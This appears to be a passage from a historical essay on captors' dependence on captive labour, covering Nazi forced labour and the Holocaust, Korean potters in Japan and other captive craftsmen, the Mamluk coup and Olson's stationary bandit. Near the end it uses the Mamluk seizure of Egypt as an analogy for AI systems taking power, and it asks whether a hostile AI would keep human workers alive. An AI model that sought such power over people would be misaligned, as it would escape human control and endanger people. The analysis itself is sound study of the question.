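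Most of the Soviet prisoners were young and had been fit enough to fight. German officials had good reason to know the value of their labor, because Germany had put about 2.5 million prisoners of war to work in the First World War, as Spoerer notes in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*. But at first the government banned Soviet prisoners from German soil because it thought them politically dangerous. In September 1941 Hermann Göring, who directed the war economy, wanted to send 100,000 of them to occupied Poland in exchange for 100,000 Polish workers. An official there objected that the prisoners were worth less than the workers.

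The policy changed when Germany did not win quickly. On 31 October 1941 the head of the armed forces high command passed on an order from Hitler to use Soviet prisoners widely in war industry, with adequate food and small wages. By then a great many were dead or too weak to work. In January 1942 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told the concentration camps to expect 100,000 Jewish men and up to 50,000 Jewish women, because no Russian prisoners were likely to arrive soon. *Mass deportations*, which prints the order, adds that most of the Jews sent to the camps for labour died within months.

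Germany replaced the dead soldiers mainly by seizing civilians. By August 1942 Fritz Sauckel, who ran labour recruitment, had supplied a million Russian workers for industry and 700,000 for farms. But in June 1943 a German official in Minsk reported that the hunts for workers had already taken 50,000 people from Belarus, and that he could not find the 130,000 more Berlin wanted. He also reported that 115,000 hectares of farmland lay unused because the SS and police had emptied and burned the villages.

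### The Baltic and Ukraine in the winter of 1941

Karl Jäger commanded an SS unit that shot most of the Jews of Lithuania. In *The Jager Report* (1941), dated 1 December, he listed 137,346 killings day by day. At Kaunas on 29 October, his men shot 9,200 people whom he called "superfluous Jews", including 4,273 children.

Jäger wrote that only "working Jews" and their families were left, about 34,500 people in three towns. If we add them to his total of people killed, about one in five were still alive. This share is rough because his list includes some non-Jews and some killings outside Lithuania, and leaves out Jews killed by other units. He had wanted to shoot the workers too, but the army and the civil administration forbade it. They "attacked me most sharply", he complained in the passage translated in *Einsatzgruppen (SS) Report from Lithuania* (1941). He accepted that the workers would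 still be needed after the winter, but proposed to sterilise the men and to kill any woman who became pregnant.

The civil governor of the region, Hinrich Lohse, had already asked Berlin whether he was to kill all Jews regardless of age, sex and the needs of the economy. His letter of 15 November is printed in *Exchange Of Letters Between Reichskommissar Lohse and the Ministry* (1941). Soon afterwards an army quartermaster complained to him that armaments plants were losing skilled workers to the shootings. Lohse told the police to spare those whom nobody local could replace. His order, which appears in *Lohse Orders Halt to Killing of Jewish Skilled Workers* (1941), also told officials to train local replacements as quickly as possible, so each exempted worker was safe, at best, until someone else had learned his job.

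Otto Bräutigam replied for the ministry on 18 December that, in principle, officials were not to take economic considerations into account. He ended by instructing them to settle any further questions directly with the regional SS and police leader. *The "Final Solution"* (Lohse and Braeutigam, 1941) gives the full exchange.

This did not settle the matter in practice. Most of the 34,500 people in Jäger's report were still alive more than a year later, because the army still wanted their work and nobody in Berlin forced it to give them up. In neighbouring Latvia, officials bargained over individual workshops. Angrick's *Annihilation Instead of Forced Labor* describes how in 1943 the police tried to withdraw six Jewish workers from one army supplier, and the firm ended up with twenty-one. That June, Himmler ordered that all the remaining Jews of the region be sent to concentration camps and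 that any not needed there be "evacuated to the east", a phrase the SS used for killing. The civil administration gave way within weeks.

In Ukraine the objections came too late. An army armaments officer reported on 2 December 1941 that police units had shot 150,000 to 200,000 Jews there without considering the economy. In his report, translated in Yad Vashem's *From a Wehrmacht Report on the Extermination of the Jews* (1941), he wrote that Jews had done almost all the skilled manual work in the cities and posed no danger as a group. He listed the loss of urgently needed craftsmen among the results of the killing, but he also listed the removal of "superfluous eaters", so he counted some of the deaths as a gain.

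### A general's protest

In early 1942 most Jews under German rule in Poland lived in the General Government, a territory run by Hans Frank. In January, officials met at the Wannsee Conference to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and Frank's deputy Josef Bühler asked them to begin in the General Government. He said labour needs would not be an obstacle, because most of the territory's 2.5 million Jews could not work. On 19 July Himmler ordered the removal of the territory's whole Jewish population by the end of the year, except for workers in five collection camps.

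Production fell immediately when the SS sent most of the people in the Warsaw ghetto to the death camp at Treblinka between July and September. Mędykowski reports that the ghetto's exports dropped from more than 15 million zlotys in July to 1.9 million in August and 1.1 million in September. Before the deportations, at least 3,000 of Warsaw's 3,500 industrial knitters were Jews, and they had trained almost no non-Jews.

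General Kurt von Gienanth, the army commander in the General Government, protested on 18 September in a memorandum titled *The Removal of the Jews From Industrial Production*. He wrote that industry employed a little over a million people, including 300,000 Jews, about 100,000 of them skilled. Jews made up 97 percent of the workers repairing uniforms in private firms. A single Jewish workshop with 168 workers supplied the metal parts for all the harnesses made in the General Government and Ukraine. Gienanth expected armaments output to fall by 25 to 100 percent and the army to repair 2,500 fewer vehicles a month. Training a skilled replacement would take several months to more than a year.

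He asked only for a delay. He agreed that the aim was to remove Jews from work as fast as possible without harming the war effort, so his argument gave the SS no reason to keep anyone alive once a replacement was ready.

Himmler replied on 9 October. In his letter, published in *Jewish Labor during the Holocaust* (1942), he refused to count tailors, furriers and shoemakers as armaments workers and ordered them into camps at Warsaw and Lublin. Jews in weapons and vehicle workshops were to move first into separate halls, then into closed factories, and finally into a few large camps, while Poles took over their jobs. Himmler added that the Jews in those camps would also "some day" disappear, as Hitler wished. He threatened ruthless measures against anyone who used the war effort as an excuse to protect Jews or his own business.

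A few days later the army and the SS agreed that the SS would consult the army before removing armaments workers. Firms would pay the SS 5 zlotys a day for each man and 4 for each woman, less 1.60 for food, and the workers would be paid nothing. At the end of 1942 an SS statistician counted 297,514 Jews in the General Government, 13 percent of the 2,284,000 listed at Wannsee. He missed people in hiding, and the Wannsee figure was an estimate.

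In December Frank complained that he had lost "trustworthy" Jewish workers and that a big construction project had stopped. He blamed orders from above, although his deputy, Bühler, had asked for the killing to start in Frank's territory. Mędykowski argues that only the SS wanted to destroy all the Jews and that every other German organisation was opposed or neutral. This argument understates the responsibility of civil officials, since both Bühler's request and Bräutigam's letter came from them.

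### November 1943

In early 1943 Himmler moved Warsaw's textile factories to camps around Lublin. The original plan included about 20,000 Jewish workers. Managers promised the workers they would be safe there, but many did not believe it, and when German forces entered the ghetto in April, Jewish fighters held them off for weeks. Himmler then pressed for the removal of every Jew left in the General Government. At a meeting on 31 May, even Friedrich-Wilhelm Krüger, his senior SS commander there, doubted this was possible, because Poles could not yet replace the Jewish precision mechanics.

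Prisoners revolted at Treblinka in August and at the Sobibór death camp on 14 October. Himmler decided that the Jews in the Lublin camps were a security threat. On 3 and 4 November SS and police units shot about 42,000 of them, including 17,000 to 18,000 at the Majdanek camp. They drove the prisoners to trenches that other prisoners had dug, and played music through loudspeakers to cover the noise. At Majdanek they kept alive 300 women, who sorted the victims' clothes, and 300 men, who had to dig up and burn bodies. In April 1944 the SS sent the women to Auschwitz and gassed them.

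The SS rented out these workers and owned some of the workshops, but it killed them anyway. It spared the workers in munitions plants farther west. At the end of 1943 about 25,000 Jewish prisoners worked in the Radom district, many of them for HASAG, a German company that made nearly all the ammunition in the General Government. On 4 January 1944 Himmler met Sauckel and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who insisted that these workers stay where they were.

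The difference probably had two causes. First, shells were harder to do without than uniforms, and a powerful minister supported the Radom prisoners. Second, the Lublin prisoners were held where Himmler feared an uprising. Both causes favoured the Radom prisoners, so we can't tell how much each mattered. But the Lublin killings came less than three weeks after the Sobibór uprising, which suggests that they happened when they did because of that fear. The Mongols seem to have killed the craftsmen of Balkh for a similar reason.

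### Rumkowski's bet

The ghetto at Łódź, which the Germans called Litzmannstadt, was in territory Germany had annexed. Its Jewish chairman, Chaim Rumkowski, believed the Germans would let the ghetto survive if it became indispensable to them. He set up dozens of workshops making uniforms and other goods, and put almost everyone who could work into them, including older children.

The Germans accepted the Łódź ghetto's labour but did not spare the people who could not work. German documents collected in Holocaust Controversies' *Mass Killing Unit of Warthegau* (2017) show how this happened in 1942. In January the secret police planned to remove 10,000 such people. In April an official wrote that Łódź would become a "working ghetto" once the unfit were gone. Over the year the police deported about 70,000 people to the killing centre at Chełmno.

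In the last of these deportations, in September, the Germans demanded the sick, the old and the children under ten. The strategy required giving them up, and Rumkowski asked parents to hand their children over, arguing that everyone would die if they refused. The police took about 15,700 people. *Wiedereröffnung aller Fabriken und Werkstätten ab den 14.IX.1942* (Biebow, 1942), a poster signed by the German manager of the ghetto, then announced that all the factories would reopen on 14 September.

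Nearly 90,000 people were left in the Łódź ghetto, and most of them stayed alive for almost two years. The ghetto outlasted every other large one in Poland. Himmler ordered the ghetto liquidated in the early summer of 1944, although Speer's officials were still asking about its output. The SS sent about 7,000 people to Chełmno and then, in August, more than 60,000 to Auschwitz, where it gassed most of them on arrival. It killed Rumkowski there too. Roughly 200,000 people had passed through the ghetto, and estimates of how many survived the war range from about 5,000 to a little over 10,000.

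In August 1944 the Red Army stood on the Vistula, little more than 100 kilometres from the Łódź ghetto. Some historians have pointed out that if it had kept advancing, it might have freed nearly 70,000 people, and later generations might have judged Rumkowski less harshly. This is possible, but the Germans were emptying the ghetto partly because the front was so near, and the Red Army's halt gave the SS time to do it. In January 1945 the Red Army reached the HASAG factories in Częstochowa so quickly that the Germans left about 5,000 Jewish workers behind.

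### Hungarian Jews, 1944

Germany occupied Hungary in March 1944. Between mid-May and early July, Hungarian police and the SS deported about 437,000 Jews, nearly all to Auschwitz. By then Germany was so short of workers that Himmler reversed his own order keeping Jews out of camps inside Germany. *On German soil* describes how the SS took many prisoners, most of them Hungarian, to satellite camps near building sites such as Kaufering in Bavaria.

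At Auschwitz, SS doctors looked at each arrival for a few seconds. They picked out about a quarter, perhaps 100,000 people, for labour and sent the others straight to the gas chambers. They usually killed healthy young women who had small children with them, because separating mothers from children caused disorder on the platform. The SS needed these women's labour and could easily see that they were fit to work, but killed them so that killing the children would go more smoothly.

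### What the work was worth

Forced labour often produced little. Hayes reports that in 1941 managers at the building firm Philipp Holzmann calculated that prisoners of war piling stone cost more than free German workers moving the same amount. At Monowitz, the chemical plant that IG Farben built near Auschwitz, the historian Bernd Wagner estimates that camp prisoners did only about 15 percent of the construction. Hayes suggests that companies took such workers partly because they had no others and partly because using them let a firm show the state that it was doing everything possible to meet its targets and deserved to keep its monopoly.

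From July to November 1942, 75,545 registered prisoners died in the concentration camps. The SS executed only about one in eight of them, according to *SS, Economy, Labor*, and most of the others died of overwork, hunger and disease. In September the justice minister had agreed to hand certain convicts to the SS for "extermination through work", according to minutes quoted in *Extermination through work*. But killing workers within a few months also meant losing whatever they had learned, and the SS later ordered improvements, at least on paper. In 1944 HASAG's managers also expected bigger rations to make Jewish workers more efficient, as quoted in *The Concerns of Dr Mumme*.

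In *Forced Laborers in Nazi Germany* (2002), the economic historian Mark Spoerer and the demographer Jochen Fleischhacker sorted forced workers into four groups by whether they could leave, whether they could improve their conditions by complaining, and how likely they were to survive. Some western Europeans had all three advantages to some degree, while concentration camp prisoners had none. Spoerer and Fleischhacker call these prisoners "less-than-slaves", because a slave's owner normally wants him to live. By their estimates, well over 90 percent of the foreign civilian workers were alive in mid-1945, compared with fewer than a third of the camp prisoners. Output followed the same order, with firms generally rating western workers close to Germans and camp prisoners at about half of a German's output or less. These ratings reflect food, health and training as well as force, so they can't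 measure the effect of fear alone.

Fear could produce good work for a while. In October 1941 a galvanising firm in Vienna asked the army to protect its Jewish electric welders from deportation. In its letter, quoted by Mędykowski, the firm claimed that one of them did almost as much as two "Aryan" specialists, because only the Jews risked something if their work was poor. The firm had an obvious reason to exaggerate. It also warned that output would fall if the men came to expect deportation whatever they did. A threat makes people work only if working averts it, so each time the SS killed useful workers, it gave those who were left less reason to work. The fighters in the Warsaw ghetto made this argument when they called for resistance in January 1943.

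According to *SS, Economy, Labor*, the managers of the V-2 programme asked the SS for prisoners in 1943 because they were short of skilled workers. After British aircraft bombed the rocket centre at Peenemünde that August, Himmler persuaded Hitler to move production into tunnels near Nordhausen. Prisoners first had to enlarge the tunnels, and thousands died in the first winter, when they slept underground. About 60,000 people passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camps and some 20,000 of them died, more than were killed by the 5,000 to 6,000 rockets the factory delivered.

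This seems to be care-intensive work under the worst kind of force, so Fenoaltea's theory predicts it should fail. Many rockets had faults, and guards hanged prisoners for suspected sabotage, but the work did not fail completely. One reason may be that managers had divided the assembly into small steps and assigned German civilians to inspect each prisoner's work. *Fordism and Unfree Labour* (Hachtmann, 2010) describes assembly-line production in Nazi Germany as a "technology of domination" as well as a way to raise output. A moving line sets the pace and exposes anyone who falls behind, so it turns some careful work into simple work that a foreman can check. Free, well-paid engineers still did the design, which nobody could divide up in this way.

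### Ideology or interest?

In *Labour and extermination* (1993), the historian Ulrich Herbert argued that Nazi ideology came before economic interest and that the leadership treated the murder of the Jews as a goal in itself. In his view, the leadership listened to economic arguments only when they did not endanger that goal, and the exemptions for Jewish workers were postponements. Local officials often cited food or housing to justify what they already wanted to do.

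Herbert was arguing partly against Götz Aly and Susanne Heim, who claimed in 1991 that German planners saw occupied Poland as overpopulated and poor, and that mass killing appealed to them as a way to modernise its economy. Their account fits some of the planning of 1940, but it is hard to reconcile with 1942, when the same territory was desperately short of workers and the SS killed skilled ones.

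Food is a better economic explanation. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the economic historian Adam Tooze links the killing in Poland to Germany's food crisis in the summer of 1942. That August, Frank's officials planned to stop feeding about 1.2 million Jews and feed only the 300,000 who still worked for Germany. To a captor short of food, killing people who can't work may look like a way to keep the others working. The food shortage helps explain the pace of the killing and why the old and the very young died first. It can't explain why the SS shot 42,000 working prisoners at Lublin after a better harvest, or why it killed the craftsmen of Ukraine.

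Christopher Browning puts more weight on local bargaining. He found that in 1940 and 1941 some German ghetto managers wanted the inhabitants to starve, while others wanted them to earn their keep and often got their way. His later study of the factory camps at Starachowice, in the Radom district, uses hundreds of survivors' testimonies to show how prisoners bribed managers and guards to stay on the work lists. Such deals decided who lived for another year. But they worked only where the central leadership had not yet insisted on killing the workers, and the ghetto managers who favoured work stopped getting their way as soon as the deportations began.

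Michael Thad Allen's findings on the SS's business managers mostly support Herbert, though Allen is sometimes cited on the other side because he took the managers' economic ambitions seriously. In Hayes's summary of those findings, the contradiction between using people and destroying them never really troubled the SS, because destruction came first. Private firms did feel the contradiction, and from 1942 they asked for prisoners in growing numbers. *The Concentration Camp Program of Extermination Through Work* records that in September 1942 Speer told Hitler the camps lacked the machines and buildings to make weapons, and proposed sending prisoners to the factories instead. Industry's demand therefore helped determine where prisoners worked and, by 1944, how many the SS selected for work.

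Herbert's thesis holds up best for the aim and the outcome. The strongest evidence against it is Himmler's reversal in 1944, when the need for labour overrode the wish to keep Germany free of Jews. But by then the SS had already killed most of the Jews it could reach, and it still gassed about three in every four Hungarian Jews. The decision in late 1941 to use Soviet prisoners as workers was a larger and more lasting change. The leadership despised these men and let them starve, but it had not set out to kill every one of them, so it could change its policy when the war went badly.

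Germany could also keep killing useful workers on ideological grounds for longer because it could seize replacements. When the SS killed a Jewish tailor in Poland, the economy lost his labor, but Sauckel could send a Ukrainian to a German farm that same week. A captor who couldn't replace the people he killed would have felt the loss sooner.

### Who was alive at the end

| Exempted for labour | Number kept | Share of the group | What followed |
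|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, December 1941 | 34,500, with families | About 20 percent | The SS closed the ghettos in 1943–44, and most people died |
| General Government, end of 1942 | 297,514 | 13 percent | The SS killed most of them in 1943 |
| Łódź, autumn 1942 | Nearly 90,000 | More than half | The SS sent almost all of those left to their deaths in 1944 |
| Lublin camps, November 1943 | About 600 at Majdanek | About 1 percent | The SS gassed the women in April 1944 |
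| Hungarian Jews, summer 1944 | About 100,000 | About 25 percent | Many died in the camps, but tens of thousands survived |

The share of people initially spared is a poor guide to how many survived. That share was highest in Łódź, yet nearly everyone there died. The date of the exemption mattered more, because an exemption saved people only if it lasted until the war ended. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of an exempted group's remaining members died each month, 57 percent of a group exempted in June 1944 would have been alive in May 1945, compared with 12 percent of a group exempted in December 1941.

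People understood that work could delay their deaths and did whatever they could to be counted as workers. Fritz Katzmann, the SS commander in Galicia, complained in 1943 that Jews paid employers to take them on and that police had caught some with ten or twenty work certificates each. Such payments amounted to a negative wage, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would imply was possible when refusing work meant death.

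The certificates protected fewer relatives as time went on. In 1941 the army's ban on shooting workers in Lithuania also covered their families. The 1942 agreement between the SS and the army in Poland did not cover dependants, and at Auschwitz in 1944 a mother could be killed because she had a young child. In 1943 an SS officer deported a three-year-old Jewish girl to a killing centre. According to a Polish witness whom the historian Raul Hilberg cites, she had shown him her hands and explained that she could work.

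## How long did captors need their captives, and could captives use that need?

In 1942 the German general who wanted to keep his Jewish workers asked the SS only for enough time to train replacements. People spared for a skill may be safe only until someone else learns it, so it matters how long that takes. Until then, the captor's need may also give them bargaining power. The best evidence comes from captors who wanted a skill their own people lacked.

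### Korean potters in Japan

Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the ruler of Japan, invaded Korea in 1592 and again in 1597. His commanders failed to conquer it but brought home many captives, including potters. Nobody in Japan could make porcelain yet, so the country imported it, and Japanese tea masters prized Korean bowls. Bang (2024), in *Korean Potters in the 17th Century*, cites Hideyoshi's 1593 order telling one of his lords, Nabeshima Naoshige, to capture Koreans skilled in fine arts and needlework. As Bang describes it, the order doesn't single out potters, but it shows that the Japanese were looking for craftsmen.

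The most famous of the potters, Yi Sampyeong, moved to Arita in southern Japan in 1616 with 18 others. Tradition credits him with finding a large deposit of porcelain stone at nearby Izumiyama. According to *History of Arita Ware*, a page from Japan's land and transport ministry, Korean potters in the town were already making a little porcelain in the 1610s but had trouble finding the stone. The Ashmolean Museum warns that many stories about the first Japanese porcelain are apocryphal, and dates the discovery to before 1610.

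The captives therefore took between one and two decades to start making porcelain in quantity, and the lack of stone probably explains much of the delay. Potters in the Satsuma domain, farther south, had no good white clay and mostly made other wares. Yi may also have learned part of his trade in Japan, since Bang reports that he died in 1653 at the age of 75, so he would have been only about 20 when the war ended.

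Yi taught his descendants and others, and people came from all over Japan to learn. In the 1640s, about fifty years after the invasions, local artists in Arita worked out how to reproduce the coloured decoration on Chinese porcelain, adding techniques from China to those the Koreans had brought. But some of these "local artists" may have been the captives' children, so it is hard to say when the Japanese could have managed without Koreans.

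It is also unclear how many of the potters went to Japan against their will. Bang concludes that some were abducted and others moved under pressure or by choice. In 1593 the Korean king approved the beheading of a potter who had spied for the Japanese, and a potter in that position would have had good reason to leave with them. According to a tradition on the local history site turuta.jp, Yi left because he would not have been safe in Korea. People in Arita might prefer a founder who came willingly, though, and few written records of the potters survive, according to ICREA's *Stories of Clay*, a summary of a European research project.

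Yi did well in Japan, where he supervised about 150 Korean potters and his descendants received land and mining rights. At the royal kiln in Korea, by contrast, the law barred potters from other work and made their children follow the same trade. Some of the potters starved in the famines of the late seventeenth century.

The Koreans at Naeshirogawa, a village in Satsuma, had less freedom than Yi. About eighty potters arrived in 1598, and their leader, Bak Pyeongui, took until 1603 to produce good wares. His lord made him village head. The potters' descendants largely ran the village themselves, but in 1676, almost eighty years after the war, new rules barred them from relationships with Japanese people from elsewhere and required outsiders to get permission to enter.

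### Silk weavers from Thebes

Roger II, the Norman king of Sicily, raided Greece in 1147 while the Byzantine emperor was busy with the Second Crusade. His men sacked Thebes and Corinth, both famous for silk, and carried off the most skilled weavers, men and women. The history site Ellopos rejects the popular claim that these captives created Sicily's silk industry.

A royal mantle now in Vienna partly supports this. Its Arabic inscription records that Roger's workshop in Palermo made it in 1133 or 1134, more than a decade before the raid. The workshop clearly had expert embroiderers, but they could have worked on imported cloth, so the Thebans may still have improved the weaving. Wu (2021), in *The metropolitan and the Theban silk industry*, notes that contemporaries praised Thebes mainly for its weaving.

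The effect on Thebes is easier to trace. The city still had a strong silk industry after the captures, although losing its best weavers should have hurt a place of perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 people. By the 1160s the traveller Benjamin of Tudela found a large Jewish community there making silk and purple cloth, and by 1195 the Turks considered Theban silk the best in the Byzantine empire. Wu hypothesizes that the local archbishop helped by building an aqueduct and religious houses for women.

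Thebes could attract new weavers and kept its customers. In the 1180s, people in Constantinople still relied heavily on weavers from Thebes and Corinth. Cairo, which lost its court as well as its craftsmen in 1517, had a harder time.

### Siege engineers at Xiangyang

Kublai Khan, the Mongol ruler of China, began the siege of Xiangyang and its sister city Fancheng in late 1268. After almost three years, one of his generals urged him to send to the west for engineers who could build machines that threw 150-pound stones. The notes to *The Book of Ser Marco Polo* summarise the Chinese account of what followed. Two Muslim engineers, Ala al-Din and Ismail, demonstrated their skill before Kublai and set up their machines outside Xiangyang in late 1272. The Mongols stormed Fancheng, and Xiangyang surrendered in March 1273. Marco Polo gave his own family the credit, but the Polos can't have reached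 Kublai's court before the end of 1274.

The Mongols already had plenty of catapults. The new ones probably differed in using a heavy counterweight, whereas men pulling ropes powered the Chinese machines.

These engineers were not prisoners of war. Kublai's nephew Abaqa, who ruled Iran, sent them at Kublai's request. The official Chinese history, quoted in *Notes on Marco Polo*, records that they travelled with their families and that Kublai gave them an official residence. They also received military rank. Refusing a request passed on by a Mongol prince would have been dangerous, so we can't tell whether they wanted to go. A Persian history says that the chief engineer's sons and assistants helped to build seven large machines. It gives him a different name, but two of the sons have the same names as Ismail's sons in the Chinese history.

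Kublai got what he wanted less than two years after asking, and the military history blog Weapons and Warfare reports that he set up a Muslim siege unit three years after the request. By 1282 the Chams, who lived in what is now Vietnam, were using "Muslim" machines against his army. They may have copied the machines from the Mongols or found their own engineers.

### The papermakers of Talas

The best-known story about captives spreading a skill is probably false. In 751 an army of the Abbasid caliphate defeated the Chinese near the river Talas in Central Asia. In the story, the victors captured Chinese papermakers and made them teach their craft in Samarkand, and papermaking spread from there through the Muslim world.

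Bloom (2005), in *Silk Road or Paper Road?*, writes that the story has no factual basis, because people in Central Asia had made paper for centuries. One piece of evidence is a mailbag of fourth-century paper letters addressed to a merchant in Samarkand. An archaeologist found the letters near Dunhuang, in China, so they show that the region's merchants used paper, but not that anyone in Samarkand made it. Better evidence comes from the archive of a local lord whom the Arabs captured in 722, which includes paper documents.

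*Conflict and Exchange on the Frontier*, a conference paper, adds that no Arabic source of the time mentions captured papermakers, and that the Chinese mostly made paper from plant fibres such as mulberry bark, while Central Asians used rags. The story of the captured papermakers seems to come from Arabic works of the eleventh and twelfth centuries, when Turkic peoples from Central Asia were taking power in the Middle East. The paper argues that historians told it to show how important the Central Asian frontier was.

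EBSCO's *Papermaking Spreads to Korea, Japan, and Central Asia* still uses the battle to explain why Chinese methods spread so fast, but also notes that Chinese sources list weavers, goldsmiths and painters among the captives but no papermakers. This omission would prove little by itself, since nobody claims the list is complete. Together with the earlier paper and the story's late date, it makes the traditional account hard to defend.

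Access to experts probably wasn't the main obstacle to the spread of papermaking. Bloom (2017), in *Papermaking*, explains that the craft needs only plant fibre, water and a screen, and that Buddhist monks carried it across Asia. They must have taken it to India too, but Indian writers were happy with palm leaves and didn't widely adopt paper for many centuries. The Abbasid government, however, needed huge numbers of records, and Baghdad was making its own paper by the late eighth century.

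### How the periods of dependence compare

The table leaves out Talas, since there were probably no captive papermakers.

| Group | When the captor got them | Sign that others had the skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean potters at Arita | 1592–98 | Local artists add Chinese techniques in the 1640s | About 50 years |
| Theban silk weavers | 1147 | Palermo already had a royal textile workshop | Unknown, perhaps very short |
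| Engineers at Xiangyang | 1271–72 | The Chams use similar machines in 1282 | About 10 years |
| Weavers from Herat | 1221 | None recorded; their colony probably lasted until 1283 | At most 62 years |
| German rocket engineers | 1946 | A Soviet minister reports in 1951 that they no longer help much | 4 to 5 years |

Most of these times are probably overestimates, because others could have learned the skill years before anyone recorded it. The 62 years for the weavers is only how long the Mongols kept the colony.

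Even so, the captor's own knowledge seems to matter at least as much as the difficulty of the skill. The rocket was by far the most complicated product in the table, but the Soviets learned to build it fastest. They had the V-2's technical documents to restore, German parts to copy, and trained engineers who already understood most of what they saw. Arita's potters, by contrast, had to work out by trial how a new kind of stone behaved in the kiln.

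Captors also needed captives for less time when the tools were simple. Anyone who watched a counterweight machine work could grasp the principle, though building an accurate one was harder. People could learn much less about how to make a bowl or a bolt of brocade by looking at the finished piece.

Training apprentices makes a captor less dependent on captives only if the captor chooses the apprentices from outside the captives' families. Yi taught all sorts of people, so the skill spread. The Mongols made weavers' children inherit their parents' trade, which preserved the skill but left the state dependent on the same families.

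At Arita, secrecy kept the Nabeshima lords dependent on their potters for longer. They moved the most skilled ones to Okawachiyama, a village that the Government of Japan (2018) describes as ringed by steep, rocky cliffs. Bang thinks they chose the remote site to stop the technique from leaking out. According to turuta.jp, a rival lord sent a spy, who got past the guards by posing as a pottery merchant's hired hand. Even so, Asia Society Japan notes that Arita remained the centre of Japanese porcelain until the nineteenth century. The stone at Izumiyama must have helped too. Keeping the method secret protected the lords' profits, but it also left them fewer people to choose from if their own potters caused trouble.

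A captor who can easily get more captives has little reason to train anyone. In 1253 the Mongols sent for a thousand households of Chinese siege specialists to serve in a campaign in Iran, and less than twenty years later Kublai fetched siege engineers from Iran to China. Allsen notes that the Mongols also built a navy quickly with Chinese and Korean maritime skills. Because they could draw experts from most of Asia, they could keep relying on foreigners without depending on any particular group.

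### What a captive could ask for

Suppose a captive weaver produces cloth worth 60 coins a month, and her captor would need a year to train a replacement. If she refuses to work and threats don't change her mind, he loses up to 720 coins, so he should be willing to make concessions worth almost that much. Once she has trained an apprentice who could take over within three months, her refusal would cost him only 180 coins. If ten other captives can weave just as well and have time to spare, her refusal would cost him almost nothing.

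A captive should therefore bargain before teaching, or not teach at all. But withholding a secret works only if everyone who knows it stays silent. If Yi and his 18 companions had each had a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others, there would have been only about a 14 percent chance that all 19 did. The first to talk could also expect a reward.

Yi seems to have taught willingly, and his family's rewards may explain why. Unlike a salary for being the only expert, mining rights would keep their value after others learned to make porcelain, and might even gain value as more potters needed stone. The German scientists in the Soviet Union had no such stake, and many stopped offering ideas when they saw that good work only delayed their return.

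Working badly is a safer way to resist than openly refusing, at least when the captor can't tell what went wrong. Bak's lord could hardly have known whether five years of poor results at Naeshirogawa were due to the clay, bad luck or reluctance. There is no sign that Bak failed on purpose, and his later promotion suggests that his lord didn't think he had. The engineers at Xiangyang would have found it much harder to hide deliberately bad work, because everyone could see whether their stones broke the walls.

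Escape was difficult for most captive craftsmen. The Koreans would have had to cross the sea to a ruined country, and Timur's guards watched the river crossing on the road out of Samarkand. Captives had a better chance of escaping when their captor's power failed, as Timur's did after his death.

Bargaining sometimes worked when captives asked for something that the captor could easily give or that benefited him. One of Herat's weavers promised the Great Khan twice the revenue if he let some of them go home, and he agreed. In 1663 the lord of Satsuma ordered Koreans living in the town of Kagoshima to move to Naeshirogawa. When they complained, he gave them house plots, three wells and silver, but still made them move.

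### The slaves who took over Egypt

The Mamluks of Egypt gained far more from their masters' need for them than any craftsman did. Mamluks were slave soldiers, and Muslim rulers had used such troops since the ninth century. Dealers sold them as boys, and most were Turks from the steppe. They converted to Islam, trained for ten years or more, and then received their freedom and an income from land. Their sons could not become Mamluks, and the land went back to the state when they died. These rules were supposed to stop them from founding dynasties, but they also meant that the ruler had to keep buying boys.

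In the 1240s the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who distrusted his relatives, bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and the sultan died during the campaign. His widow and a few officials hid his death while the Mamluks defeated the crusaders at Mansurah. The sultan's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne, and in April 1250 the Egyptians captured Louis. Turanshah threatened to remove the senior Mamluks, and they killed him on 2 May.

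The Mamluks put the sultan's widow on the throne, then gave power to one of their own officers and made a child from the old dynasty the nominal sultan. They ruled Egypt for 267 years. They also took over the buying and training of new slave soldiers, so nobody outside the group could decide who joined it.

Some writers on AI have recently read the coup as a warning about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In this reading, the Mamluks stand for AI systems and the sultan's family for humanity. The Mamluks were carefully trained and loyal at first, but they took power in a crisis. They didn't need superhuman intelligence to do this; they only had to be better than anyone else at a vital job and able to act together.

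The Mamluk coup is a fair warning about giving servants control of an army, though one successful coup can't show how often such servants rebel. In that warning, AI is in the servants' position, whereas in the argument from dependence an AI is the captor and humans are the captives. To apply the coup to that argument, we have to ask whether useful humans could turn on a hostile AI as the Mamluks turned on Turanshah.

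Craftsmen could rarely do anything similar. The Mamluks had weapons and horses, lived together and knew their commanders. By 1250 the senior ones were free men with land and rank. Turanshah's family could not do without them even for a few weeks, because a foreign army was in the country. A khan could wait months for brocade, and he had soldiers to use against the weavers.

Refusing to work also hurt craftsmen sooner than it hurt the captor, because many of them depended on him for food. The engineers at Xiangyang came closest to the Mamluks' position, since they had a rare military skill that Kublai wanted at once. But they commanded no army, and he had thousands of men who could learn to operate the machines once they were built.

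The Ottomans apparently judged the danger the same way after they conquered Egypt. They soon let Cairo's deported builders go home, but not the Mamluk soldiers.

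## Would it pay a hostile AI to keep human workers alive?

Few captive craftsmen could force their captor to treat them well, so their treatment depended mainly on what he stood to gain from it. The economist Mancur Olson based a theory of government on this kind of calculation, to explain why a ruler who could take everything his subjects own may take only part of it. Another economist, Henry Thompson, has applied this theory to AI.

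### Bandits who stay

Olson got the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. These warlords taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Yet Olson writes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated.

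A roving bandit takes whatever he finds, because anything he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. His victims then have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit, who stays and keeps other thieves out, gets more in the long run if he takes only a regular share. He also gains by stopping his subjects from killing one another and by providing public services that raise production. Olson calls this stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest", and compares the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison also fits because a rancher sells an animal for meat once it is worth more dead.

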